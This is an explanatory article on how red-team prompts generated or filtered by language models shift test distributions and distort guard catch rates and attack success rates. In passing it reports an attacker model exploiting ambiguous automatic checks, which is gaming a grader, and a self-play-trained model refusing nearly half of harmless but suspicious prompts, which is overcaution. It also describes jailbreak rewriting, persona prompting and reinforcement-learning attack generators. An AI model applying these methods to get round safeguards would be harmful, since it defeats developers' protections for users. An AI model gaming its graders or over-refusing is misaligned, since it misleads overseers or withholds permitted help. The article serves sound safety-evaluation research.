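# Distribution shift in red-team prompts written or filtered by other models

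## What does a catch rate measure, and where do other models enter the test?

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before anyone else does. The term comes from US military wargames, in which part of a force played the enemy. Computer security borrowed it first, and AI development later (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025, *When Testing AI Tests Us*). Red teaming a language model mostly means sending it red-team prompts, which are inputs written to make the model do something it should refuse. The model under test is called the target model. Many developers also use a guard, a separate classifier that flags harmful prompts or responses, and testers often measure the guard on its own.

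Such a test usually produces a percentage. For example, a guard might flag 90% of the harmful prompts, or a set of attacks might succeed 12% of the time. That figure depends on the prompts as well as on the guard or chatbot, and language models now do much of the writing, rewriting and sorting of those prompts. Statisticians speak of distribution shift when the cases in a test differ systematically from the cases that the result should describe. The reference distribution is the population that the tester wants to describe, such as everything that malicious users will send next year, and the test distribution is the population that the tester's methods actually produce.

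### From a list of harms to a verdict

Test designers first decide which harms count. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four AI companies. Several of the researchers used that summary to write harmful behaviours by hand, and the finished benchmark contains 510. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic worked from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that separates permitted from forbidden content.

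Someone then has to turn each harm into actual requests, or seeds. Some people still write these by hand. *AdversaBench* (2026), which tests ordinary failures such as ignored length limits rather than harmful content, uses 45 handwritten seeds, and its writers decided what a correct answer would look like before any judge saw a response. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* that this step needs little human writing. They gave a model the opening of a list of questions to ask someone and sampled half a million different questions from it. Sharma and colleagues had a helpful-only model, one trained to follow instructions but not trained to refuse, write the queries for their guard's training data.

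A plain seed may look nothing like what a determined attacker would send, so testers rewrite it by translating it, encoding it, or setting it inside a story. A model that writes or rewrites prompts is called a generator. In *AutoRISE* (2026), the generator starts with nine attack techniques and applies them to eight categories of harm. In *AdversaBench*, an attacking model alters the seed and the target responds to the result. This repeats for up to five rounds or until the judges confirm a failure, so the final set of prompts depends partly on the target's own answers.

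The next step is filtering, in which a person, a rule or a model decides which candidates to keep. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed their behaviours several times to remove or alter requests that many people might make for innocent reasons, such as one for encryption code. *AutoRISE* uses a rule to discard outputs that are too short or too long, or that begin like a refusal, because a generator sometimes declines to write the attack. For one of their evaluation sets, Sharma and colleagues kept only prompts that drew a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, and used language models to judge which answers were harmful.

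The surviving prompts go to the target model or the guard, where problems can still arise. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts and had to check for a "helpful mode" in which a guard produced substantive content instead of a verdict.

The last step of the test is judging the result. For a guard, the tester only compares the guard's flag with the prompt's existing label. For a target model, a judge has to read the response and decide whether the attack worked. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to act as the judge. *AutoRISE* takes a majority vote among three models from different companies. *AdversaBench* also uses three models, and sends disagreements to a fourth.

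A model can do every step that people used to do, so an evaluation can now run from policy summary to final score with very little human reading.

### Why testers hand these steps to models

The oldest reason for using models to write test prompts is the cost of human writers. Perez and colleagues argued that paying people to write test cases limits both the number and the variety of failures a test can find. Their half a million generated questions drew 18,444 offensive replies from the target chatbot, a failure rate of 3.7%. The human-written attack dataset they used for comparison had 2,598 questions of the same type. Two years later, Mazeika and colleagues similarly argued that manual red teaming scales poorly and cannot explore the full range of situations a model will encounter.

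The human red-teaming programme that Sharma and colleagues ran gives an idea of how much money and time such work takes. They invited 405 people, paid $95,000 in bounties, and estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours in total. This produced 113 reports. Each report described a strategy meant to work across ten forbidden questions, which is far harder to produce than a single prompt. Still, the held-out part of their machine-written evaluation set alone contains 5,681 attack attempts.

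Having a model write the prompts also keeps some harmful text away from staff. Pendse and colleagues collect reports of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress among red-teamers, who have to play the malicious user as well as read the model's replies. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes an early human effort that gave workers warnings, previews that let them skip a transcript, and encouragement to take breaks. The extent of the harm remains unclear. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects, and *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) still describes that research as limited. Much of the case for harm rests on parallels with content moderators.

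### The rates

The catch rate of a guard is the number of harmful prompts it flags, divided by the number of harmful prompts in the test. Recall and true positive rate are other names for the same quantity. (For a guard that reads responses, harmful responses take the place of harmful prompts.)

A catch rate depends on what counts as a catch. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audits a defence against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. The defence can deny an input or refer it onward. The same run yields a catch rate of 94.77% or 0.80%, depending on which outcomes the auditor includes.

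A guard's false positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. For a judge, it is the share of failed attacks wrongly scored as successes. A guard's catch rate means little without its false positive rate, because a guard that flags everything catches every attack. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found a detector that caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs. A test set made only of attacks cannot reveal this problem, because measuring the false positive rate requires harmless prompts.

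Developers often estimate the rate from live traffic, which works as long as harmful requests are rare there. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to their red-teamers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Their later version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a flag rate of 0.05% for that version's successor.

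The usual measure for target models is the attack success rate (ASR). Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, define it as the average of the success judgements over all attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, object that the name is misleading because the published rates count attack goals. A goal is the underlying harmful request, and a tester may try many attacks on each one. If each attack independently succeeds 1% of the time and a tester makes 100 attacks per goal, the expected success rate is 1% when counting attacks and about 63% when counting goals with at least one success.

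Catch rate and ASR are related but do not add up to 100%, because the target model may refuse a prompt that the guard misses, or answer it too vaguely for the attack to count as a success.

### A catch rate is an average over prompts

Write p(x) for the share of the test that prompt x makes up, and c(x) for the chance that the guard flags x. The catch rate is then

C = Σ p(x) c(x)

where the sum runs over the harmful prompts. If the guard always gives the same verdict on the same input, c(x) is either 0 or 1. ASR has the same form once c(x) becomes the chance that attack x succeeds, which Freenor and colleagues estimate by repeating each attack against a randomly seeded target.

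The values c(x) depend on the guard, while the weights p(x) depend on who or what assembled the prompts. A catch rate is therefore a property of a guard and a prompt distribution together, and it is incomplete when quoted for the guard alone. Perez and colleagues included this qualification in 2022, writing that if no test case draws a harmful reply, the target is probably low-risk "on the distribution of tested cases".

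An example with made-up numbers illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose harmful requests come in three kinds. Blunt ones ask for the harmful thing outright, disguised ones wrap it in a story or a role, and indirect ones never name it. A guard catches 98% of the blunt requests, 70% of the disguised ones and 40% of the indirect ones. One test uses prompts written by people, and another uses prompts from a model that mostly produces blunt requests.

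| Kind of request | Guard catches | Share of human mix | Share of model-written mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 98% | 20% | 70% |
| Disguised | 70% | 50% | 25% |
| Indirect | 40% | 30% | 5% |
| **Catch rate** | | **66.6%** | **88.1%** |

On the human mix, the guard's catch rate is 0.20 × 98 + 0.50 × 70 + 0.30 × 40 = 66.6%. On the model-written mix, it is 0.70 × 98 + 0.25 × 70 + 0.05 × 40 = 88.1%. The guard is the same in both tests, so the prompts account for the entire 21.5-point difference. Both figures are correct for their own mix. The 88.1% applies when 70% of harmful requests are blunt, so it will mislead anyone whose real attackers write like the people behind the human mix.

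The catch rates of real guards differ between kinds of attack by at least this much. *When Benchmarks Lie* compares a production guard, LG, with a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a language model. At similar false positive rates (3.0% and 3.7%), LG catches 97.4% of plainly harmful requests and the probe 64.7%. On jailbreaks, prompts that use a trick to get around a model's safeguards, the probe leads by 30.6 points. Which of the two catches more overall therefore depends on the mix of prompts. For a test made of these two kinds alone, these figures imply that LG leads when plain requests make up more than about 48% of the prompts, and the probe leads below that.

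Test sets can be lopsided without anyone planning it. In the corpus behind the prompt-injection audit, two attack labels cover 3,393 of the 3,479 malicious records, while fifteen attack types appear only once each. The overall catch rate on that corpus is therefore, in practice, the catch rate on those two labels. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), by contrast, states explicitly that its pooled rates weight each category of harm by its share of the evaluation set.

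### Three ways for the rate to move

A catch rate may differ between two tests because the mix of prompts changed, as in the table. It may also differ because some of the prompts are no longer harmful, or because the system now responds differently to the same prompt. These causes call for different remedies, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell them apart.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, uses the term covariate shift for a change in only the mix of test items. Its example is a mathematics benchmark with too many easy items, which overstates accuracy even though the model's behaviour on each item stays the same. This kind of shift is the easiest to correct, because reweighting the old results can fix it.

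Changes in whether prompts are truly harmful distort the catch rate differently. C is a sum over harmful prompts, so it should exclude harmless prompts labeled "harmful". Suppose the guard catches 666 of 1,000 prompts in the human mix, and 100 harmless prompts with the wrong label are then added. If the guard lets all 100 through, the reported catch rate falls from 66.6% to 60.5% (666 out of 1,100), although the guard has made no new mistake.

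Such labels are often based on where a prompt came from. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), for instance, counts every query it uses as "harmful by construction". This assumption can be wrong even for prompts in published benchmarks. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten prompts that an earlier study had classified as political activities forbidden by OpenAI's policy. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two prompts that broke no rule. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* used GPT-4o-mini to sort the prompts of three widely used benchmarks by type of harm, and the model classified some as "other / not clearly harmful".

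The remaining possibility is a change in c(x) itself, which the Stanford chapter calls concept drift. (The chapter's third category, label shift, concerns how common each outcome is, not whether prompts are mislabeled.) Sometimes an update to the underlying model causes the change. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies probes that stay fixed through such updates. It counts a probe as damaged if its false positive rate on the same harmless prompts at least doubles or at least halves. Rewording a detector's instructions can also change c(x). *When Benchmarks Lie* tried four versions of the instructions for a language model acting as detector, on one fixed set of 10,054 prompts. The share of indirect injections it caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. Reweighting old results cannot correct for a change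 in c(x), so the tester has to run the system again.

The mix also affects how much the catch rate moves when the system changes. Suppose an update lowers the invented guard's catch rate on disguised requests from 70% to 60%. Its overall catch rate falls 5 points on the human mix, to 61.6%, but only 2.5 points on the model-written mix, to 85.6%. A tester who used the human mix before the update and the model-written mix after it would report a rise from 66.6% to 85.6%, and might well conclude that the guard had improved when it had got worse.

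Published results usually don't separate the causes of a difference in catch rate. *NodeSyn* (2026) ran the same guard over exchanges about self-harm that began with human-written, generic synthetic and more elaborately structured synthetic queries. The guard flagged 0.07%, 0.19% and 0.56% of them, respectively. The highest rate is eight times the lowest, but the queries and responses both differ across the three sets, and the share of exchanges that should be flagged may differ too.

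Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic measured an attack success rate (ASR) of about 14% on a sample of prompts from the human programme, against a model with ordinary safety training and no guard. The ASR was only about 16% against a helpful-only model, which has no training to refuse, so refusals explain very little of the low rate. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards, leaving prompts that no longer asked for the harmful information. On the machine-composed set, from which they had removed every prompt that failed on a helpful-only model, the ASR against a safety-trained model without a guard was 86%. The two measurements also differ in their target questions, model versions and grading rules, so the gap between 14% and 86% cannot be attributed to any single difference.

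## How do prompts written by a model differ from prompts written by people?

Perez and colleagues used the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher to generate test questions and measured how many questions were themselves offensive. The share was 36% for questions written by paid human adversaries, 2.3% for those Gopher wrote from a simple prompt, and at most 19% after training that rewarded Gopher for success. A guard that flags offensive wording would therefore flag a much larger share of the human questions, regardless of how well it detects politely worded provocations. Perez and colleagues concluded that manual and automatic red teaming find different failures and complement each other.

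The generation method largely determines how much a model-written set of prompts differs from a human-written one, because each method makes some prompts more likely than others.

### What each generation method favours

In plain prompting, the tester gives the generator an instruction or an opening line and samples many continuations. The output reflects habits the generator learned in training. Perez and colleagues warn that a biased generator will write more about some topics and demographic groups than others. They sampled hundreds of thousands of questions partly to make sure that rarer subjects appeared at all. A larger sample is more likely to include rare prompts, but they still make up the same small share of the test. Plain prompting also tends to produce blunt requests. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRed*, asked a model directly for harmful instructions and found that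 many were too simple and had too little context to elicit a risky answer.

Adding examples to a prompt makes the output more like those examples. Perez and colleagues put five earlier questions into each prompt, favouring those that had provoked offensive replies. They drew each question with probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is a classifier's estimate of the chance that the chatbot's reply was offensive, and T was 0.1. A question with r = 0.9 was therefore about 55 times as likely to be drawn as one with r = 0.5. The new questions provoked offensive replies more often and stayed about as varied as before. Fine-tuning Gopher on the successful questions worked about as well but produced less varied questions.

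Diao and colleagues used personas instead. They put a short description of an invented person, such as an engineer or a pharmacist, before the instruction, and the generator wrote what that person might ask. This favours professional, well-informed questions, and hostile or inexpert attackers hardly appear. In the harder of their two finished test sets, 21% of the prompts came from healthcare and wellness personas, 19% from construction and 14% from manufacturing. Half of the personas were advanced users, and only 2.4% had a negative attitude. Because the team had already selected these prompts for predicted success, the shares reflect that selection as well as the personas.

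Rewriting seed prompts changes their wording but not the list of harms they cover, so any harm missing from the seeds will also be missing from the rewrites. Diao and colleagues argue that such rewrites stay too close in meaning to their seeds, but their own measurements suggest that rewrites can instead be too similar to each other. Their diversity score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A higher score means less similar texts. For CodeChameleon, a method that disguises requests with a fixed encoding scheme, the rewrites scored 0.75 when compared with their seeds but only 0.29 when compared with each other, because they had all moved towards the same template. A guard might therefore catch nearly all of them or miss nearly all of them, depending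 on whether it recognised the template.

Reinforcement learning goes further than the other methods because it changes the generator itself. The generator writes a prompt, the target answers, a classifier scores the harm in the answer, and training makes high-scoring prompts more likely. Perez and colleagues used this method to raise the share of offensive replies from 3.7% with plain prompting to over 40%. But 78% of the resulting questions contained the word "invisible", because questions about being invisible drew offensive replies and training reinforced them.

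A more cautious version of the same training produced questions about as varied as the human ones and about as likely to provoke an offensive reply. Across the whole experiment, though, plain prompting, prompting with examples, reinforcement learning and the human dataset each traded some success for diversity or the reverse, and none was best on both measures.

### Why a reward for success causes mode collapse

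Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse: the generator's output shrinks to a few patterns. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, trace it to the training objective, which is to maximise

E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the generator being trained and π_ref is the model it started from. R(y) scores how harmful the target's reply y is. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term measures how far the generator's distribution over prompts has moved from the starting model's, and β sets how heavily the objective penalises that movement.

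The first term depends only on the average score, so a generator that repeats one prompt with a 90% success rate does as well on it as a generator with a thousand different prompts that each succeed 90% of the time. Training also works against variety, because once the generator has found a few prompts that work, each success makes it more likely to repeat them and less likely to find others.

The penalty for departing from the starting model slows this loss of variety. By a standard result, the best possible generator under this objective gives each prompt x a probability proportional to π_ref(x) · e^(R(x)/β), where π_ref(x) is the prompt's probability under the starting model, R(x) is the average score of the replies to x, and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose one prompt scores 0.9 and another scores 0.5. With β = 0.1, the ratio of their probabilities is about 55 times what it was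 under the starting model. With β = 1, it is only about 1.5 times. A heavy penalty therefore keeps the prompts varied by keeping them close to what the starting model would have written. Hong and colleagues found that it also made the prompts much less effective.

Rewarding the generator for successful attacks makes the weights p(x) in the formula C = Σ p(x) c(x) depend on the chances of success c(x). The attack success rate (ASR) then rises during training even if the target never changes, because the generator keeps shifting weight towards the prompts most likely to succeed.

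Hong and colleagues tried to preserve variety by also rewarding the generator for randomness and for prompts that differed from earlier ones in wording and meaning. In one experiment, a small generator added a few words to the start of a film review, and the target, GPT-2, had to continue the text. The added rewards led to about as many toxic continuations as ordinary reinforcement learning, with much more varied prompts. On instruction-following tasks, they increased the number of successful prompts and their variety. A rival method that rewarded variety in the target's replies did not make the prompts more varied, probably because a generator can get new replies with kinds of prompt it has already used.

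GPT-2 was small and old even then, but the same problem appeared at a much larger scale at OpenAI in 2026. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker, mainly on prompt injection, while training the target models ("defenders") to resist it. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Training against many defenders countered this, especially when they resisted different types of attack. No single strategy then worked on all of them, so the attacker had to look for each defender's weakness.

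To demonstrate the effect, Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine fixed defenders, then replayed the attacks found against each defender on the other eight. Some attacks did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them. This is evidence that attacks vary between defenders, but an attacker could pass this check and still repeat itself against each one. Wallace and colleagues do report varied attacks within a single scenario, but they judged this by inspection, and they describe the original collapse without giving figures.

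The reward can also train a generator to exploit mistakes in the scoring. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, the target had instructions to avoid certain Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The automatic check counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often exploited such ambiguous cases. The mix of attacks also changed during training, from simple attacks early on to more elaborate ones later, so the prompts in a test set depend on when the developer stops training the attacker.

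### Do human prompts really succeed less often?

Diao and colleagues report that machine-written prompts succeed far more often than human ones. They tested eight models on four prompt sets that they class as human red teaming, and none of these sets exceeded an attack success rate (ASR) of 7.7% on any model. Their own AutoRed-Hard set scored between 44% and 84%. They suggest that human prompts fail because their meaning is less complex.

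AutoRed-Hard and the human sets are not fully comparable, because AutoRed-Hard contains only prompts that Diao and colleagues expected to succeed. They trained a verifier to predict how many of six smaller models would answer a prompt harmfully, and kept the prompts with a score of six. Such prompts are rare. In a separate run with 100,000 persona-based prompts, 42 scored six, 331 scored five, and 88,564 scored zero. Diao and colleagues describe no similar selection for the human sets.

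They also refined weak prompts by having the generator rewrite them, and then tested the versions from before and after. This makes a fairer comparison possible:

| Prompt set | ASR on GPT-4o | ASR on Llama 3.1 70B | ASR on Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four "human" sets (lowest to highest) | 0–3.1% | 1.0–6.9% | 1.0–3.4% |
| AutoRed prompts before refinement | 6.0% | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| The same prompts after refinement | 61.5% | 71.5% | 72.2% |
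| AutoRed-Hard | 81.8% | 81.3% | 83.1% |
| "Jailbroken" set | 30.5% | 14.4% | 30.0% |

Before refinement, the machine-written prompts did only slightly better than the human ones. Most of the advantage came from rewriting and selection, which a tester could also apply to human prompts. The automated category also includes human work. Diao and colleagues list the "Jailbroken" set, in the last row, under automated red teaming, but they describe its techniques as manually designed. The "human" label is imprecise too, because they describe HarmfulQ, one of the four sets, as carefully curated without saying that people wrote its questions.

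Personas produced more very strong prompts but made the typical prompt weaker, at least according to the verifier. When Diao and colleagues generated another 100,000 prompts without personas, only 26 scored five or six, compared with 373 with personas. But fewer of the prompts without personas scored zero (76,507, compared with 88,564).

A high success rate also doesn't show that the prompts asked for anything harmful. In one published example from AutoRed-Hard, a satellite engineer asks about overlooked security flaws in communication protocols, and GPT-4o lists weaknesses along with their fixes. A real engineer could easily ask this, and the answer doesn't seem like a safety failure. When Diao and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B whether each prompt was risky, it flagged 16% of AutoRed-Hard but at least 96% of every human-written set. They conclude that the AutoRed prompts hide their intent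 well. But many of those prompts may have no harmful intent, in which case 16% understates the share of harmful prompts that the model caught.

### What diversity and coverage scores miss

Developers of automated methods often measure diversity to address worries that their prompts are too narrow. In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) go further and claim that their prompts cover a range comparable to a human-curated benchmark. Their system starts from the names of 314 risk categories. One component breaks each category into specific harms and situations, and another writes prompts that vary the targeted group, the technical approach and the setting. The system replaces prompts that keep failing with new ones modelled on successful prompts. On Llama 3 8B, the final prompts had an attack success rate of 90%, compared with 21% for AIR-Bench, a human-curated benchmark covering the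 same categories.

The evidence for the coverage claim is a plot of embeddings of prompts from AutoRedTeamer, AIR-Bench and PAIR, a method in which a model repeatedly refines a given prompt. The AutoRedTeamer prompts spread more widely than PAIR's and lie closer to the human-curated prompts from AIR-Bench. But the plot includes only successful prompts, from three of the 43 broader categories, chosen at random. Two sets of prompts can look alike in such a plot even if their failed prompts, which also count towards the ASR, differ completely. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the system may find narrow exploits specific to one model, and that the biases of its component models limit the variety of its prompts.

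Counting the topics in a set of model-written prompts does not show how well the set represents real attacks. A system given 314 categories will cover all of them by design, but it could do so with one blunt question about each. A guard that struggles with disguised requests would then get an excellent score. Topic coverage also does not measure how often real attackers ask about each topic, or account for harms missing from the list.

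Average embedding distance can also give a high score to a set that repeats a few very different prompts. Suppose a set contains 1,000 prompts made from ten unrelated templates, with 100 identical copies of each. If the templates have zero similarity to each other, only about 10% of all pairs are alike, and the set gets a diversity score of 0.90. A generator that had collapsed onto ten patterns could therefore score higher than AutoRed-Hard, which is one of the most varied sets in the literature and scored 0.83. Hong and colleagues make a related point about randomness, that a handful of very different prompts can count as diverse and still cover little of what would work against the target.

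Embeddings may also reflect the wrong features of a prompt. The same request can have very different embeddings depending on whether it comes from a nurse or a builder. Changing a single word can also make a harmless question harmful while barely moving its embedding. Self-BLEU, which Perez and colleagues used, measures word overlap, so it can rate two prompts as different when they ask for the same thing in entirely different words.

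None of these scores uses the reference distribution. Maximum diversity would be a poor goal for a representative test. The randomness reward that Hong and colleagues added pushes a generator towards a uniform distribution, and no real group of attackers chooses its prompts uniformly.

### Automation in a large human dataset

Users of Crucible, a platform run by the security company Dreadnode, try to break systems built on language models, for example by getting a model to reveal a secret string. They choose their own methods. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they automated at least part of their work on it, compared with 47.6% when they worked by hand.

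Automation's advantage depended heavily on the challenge. On "probe", 80% of users with automation succeeded, compared with 17% without it. On "librarian", 25% of users with automation succeeded, compared with 41% without it. Manual users had the higher success rate on five of the 30 challenges. Comparisons on individual challenges are shaky, since only about five users automated "probe" and about four automated "librarian". Mulla and colleagues found that automation did best on challenges that required systematic exploration, and that manual work sometimes did better on those that required creative reasoning.

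In these figures, "automated" means that a script appeared to send the prompts. A person may well have written them, so the figures should not be read as a comparison of human-written and model-written prompts. More than half of the automated cases also included manual sessions. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, while manual ones averaged 8. Across the platform, 1.97% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt independently had that chance, 8 attempts would succeed at least once about 15% of the time, and 472 attempts almost always. Real attempts are not independent, but the number of attempts could explain much of the advantage of automated sessions even if the prompts were no different.

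Users' choice of when to automate also distorts the comparison. Mulla and colleagues point out that few people write a script for a challenge they can solve in minutes, so people automate harder challenges more often. Successful manual work took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated work.

### How much the writer's ability matters

Attack prompts written by a more capable model succeed more often against the same target. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models on 50 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. They first removed the attackers' tendency to refuse, so refusals would not obscure differences in ability. They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice exam for language models. An attacker's average success rate rose almost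 linearly with its exam score, with a correlation above 0.84. Scores in social sciences such as psychology predicted success better than scores in science and engineering.

Success also depended on the gap between the two models. Panfilov and colleagues define the gap as δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). Their median curve across targets is

logit(ASR) = 1.73δ − 0.79

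If a model that scores 62% on the exam attacks one that scores 38%, the curve predicts an ASR of about 71%. If they swap roles, it predicts about 8%. A low ASR may therefore mean only that the tester used a weak generator. The curve has exceptions, notably four early Llama models that resisted attacks much better than their exam scores would suggest.

Part of this difference may show up only in hard scenarios. Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, the model it was trained from, on ten data-theft scenarios. The two made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. A test made mostly of easy scenarios could make the two models look equally good.

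A generator's capability matters less if it refuses to write the prompts. Diao and colleagues ran their pipeline with three generators and counted the prompts that scored at least five. The small Mistral-7B produced 4,512 and the much larger Mistral Large produced 1,944. Llama 3 8B produced none, which they attribute to its stronger safety training. Panfilov and colleagues saw a clean effect of capability partly because they had removed refusals beforehand.

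Neither experiment measured whether stronger generators write more human-like prompts. A rise in attack success rate does not imply that they do, because a generator can become more effective by writing prompts that are less like a person's.

Human red-teamers also vary widely in ability. Panfilov and colleagues assign the human attacker a single MMLU-Pro score, 89.8%, to forecast how human red-teamers will fare against future models. Among Crucible users, about 41% never solved a challenge, and the median user made 18 attempts. One user made 37,698, nearly 18% of the total, so a random sample of prompts from those logs would be weighted heavily toward that one person's. In scenarios from a prompt-injection competition, Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 roughly matched human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and that GPT-Red substantially beat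 them. They add that people may still find new kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

What people are paid or rewarded for probably also affects the prompts they write. The human adversaries in the comparison by Perez and colleagues were paid to provoke a chatbot, while Crucible users try to solve a challenge and can make as many attempts as they like. The bounties in the Anthropic programme resemble the success reward in reinforcement learning and may likewise push people towards whatever satisfies the grader. None of these projects varied the incentive while keeping the task the same, so the size of its effect is unknown.

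## What happens when the writing model refuses or softens a request?

Suppose a tester asks a safety-trained model to turn a request for a phishing email into a red-team prompt. The model may refuse. It may soften the request, for example into a question about how staff can recognise phishing emails. It may change the topic, for example to writing a staff newsletter. Or it may rewrite the request faithfully, still asking for the phishing email but in different words.

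It can be hard to tell a softened rewrite from a faithful one. *DARWIN* (2026), a project that develops both attacks and a guard, gives GPT-4o rules for deciding. A rewrite may change the wording, language or fictional setting as long as it still asks for the same thing. Sharing a topic or keywords with the original is not enough. A rewrite fails if it asks for prevention, criticism or general discussion instead of harmful help, keeps only part of the request, or leaves the request ambiguous. Because GPT-4o sees both texts, the rules also forbid using the original to fill in an intent that the rewrite lacks.

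These rules put softening and drift in the same category, but the two affect a test differently. A softened prompt is usually no longer harmful, so its label is wrong. A drifted prompt may still be harmful but on a different topic, in which case its label is right but the test's mix of topics has changed. A refusal also changes the mix, because it removes a request.

### Refusals remove some requests more than others

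*CoP* (Xiong, Chen and Ho, 2025) used Grok-2 to choose rewriting strategies for the 400 text requests in HarmBench. Grok-2 refused 16 of these requests when given them directly. Thirteen were standard requests, which ask for something harmful outright, and three were contextual requests, which come with background text. None concerned copyright.

HarmBench has 200 standard requests, 100 contextual requests and 100 copyright requests, so the refusal rates were 6.5%, 3% and 0%, respectively. With so few refusals, the difference between standard and contextual requests could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between standard and copyright requests, because if the 13 refusals had fallen at random among them, the probability of all 13 being standard would be only about 0.5%.

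Losing 16 requests cannot distort the overall attack success rate (ASR) much. If a share f of the requests is lost, the measured rate is off by f × (r − x), where r is the success rate on the remaining requests and x is what it would have been on the lost ones. With f = 4%, the error is at most 4 points, or 6.5 points for standard requests alone. But the maximum error rises with the refusal rate, and some generators, such as the Llama 3 8B that Diao and colleagues tried, seem to refuse far more.

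Even a fairly compliant generator can refuse some of the most explicit requests. Grok-2 did, although Xiong and colleagues had chosen it partly because it was willing to write jailbreak prompts. They added a preliminary rewriting step and report that it eliminated the refusals. This keeps all 400 requests in the test, but another round of rewriting could also alter them.

Training can make a generator refuse more often. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained one model to play both attacker and defender. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained this way without private reasoning, its compliance with harmless prompts that looked suspicious fell from 98% to 53%. Qwen2.5 14B still complied with 95% after the same training. These figures come from the defending role, but the same model also writes the attacks,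 so a Llama generator trained this way might start refusing to write them. The test set would then lose requests as training went on.

### What a helpful-only generator fixes

Testers often avoid refusals by using a helpful-only generator, as Sharma and colleagues did, or by removing a model's refusals, as Panfilov and colleagues did. Removal can be incomplete. Liu and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a variant without its safety training. On OR-Bench-Toxic, a set of plainly toxic requests, the original responded safely 86.4% of the time and the variant 1.4%. On harmful requests from another benchmark, XSTest, the original responded safely 92% of the time, and the variant still did so 29% of the time.

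Some of those safe responses may have been harmless answers instead of refusals. The tests measured how the models answer harmful requests, which is only indirect evidence of how they would rewrite them. Removing the safety training also seems to have weakened instruction following, since the variant scored 19.7 on the AlpacaEval 2 test, compared with 24.7 for the original. A generator that follows instructions less well may also be worse at keeping a request intact.

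A generator that never refuses can still change a prompt's intent. *xJailbreak* (2025) rewrites prompts with a version of Llama 3 8B modified to process malicious instructions. It still uses a language model to score how well each rewrite keeps the original intent. The training reward is a weighted sum of this score and a score for how closely the rewrite resembles harmless prompts. A rewrite can therefore lose some of the original intent and still earn a high reward if it looks harmless enough.

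Softening is also harder to notice than refusal, because testers can count the prompts that the model refused to write, but a softened prompt looks like any other in the test set.

### Drift during repeated rewriting

Each round of rewriting can move a prompt further from the original request. To limit this, Xiong and colleagues had a model score each rewritten prompt's similarity to the original from 1 to 10, and discarded prompts with the lowest score. When they repeated the experiment without this check, using 50 requests against Llama 2 7B, average similarity fell from 8.9 to 6.36 and the attack success rate fell from 88% to 76%.

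Xiong and colleagues explain that without the check, prompts tended to contain different and less harmful questions. The ASR fell by only six requests out of 50, which could be chance, but their explanation makes sense given how they judged success. They used the HarmBench classifier, which compares each response with the original request. If a prompt has drifted, a full answer to it will usually count as a failure. A judge that only checked whether the target had answered the prompt would count the same response as a success. Drift can therefore lower or raise the ASR, depending on the judge.

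Liu and colleagues measured something similar during training, which they call revision faithfulness. Their attacker had to make harmful and harmless seed prompts more deceptive without changing whether they were harmful. They counted a rewrite as faithful if a classifier, WildGuard, gave it the same label as its seed. When they trained only the attacker, against a fixed defender, revision faithfulness fell to about 60%.

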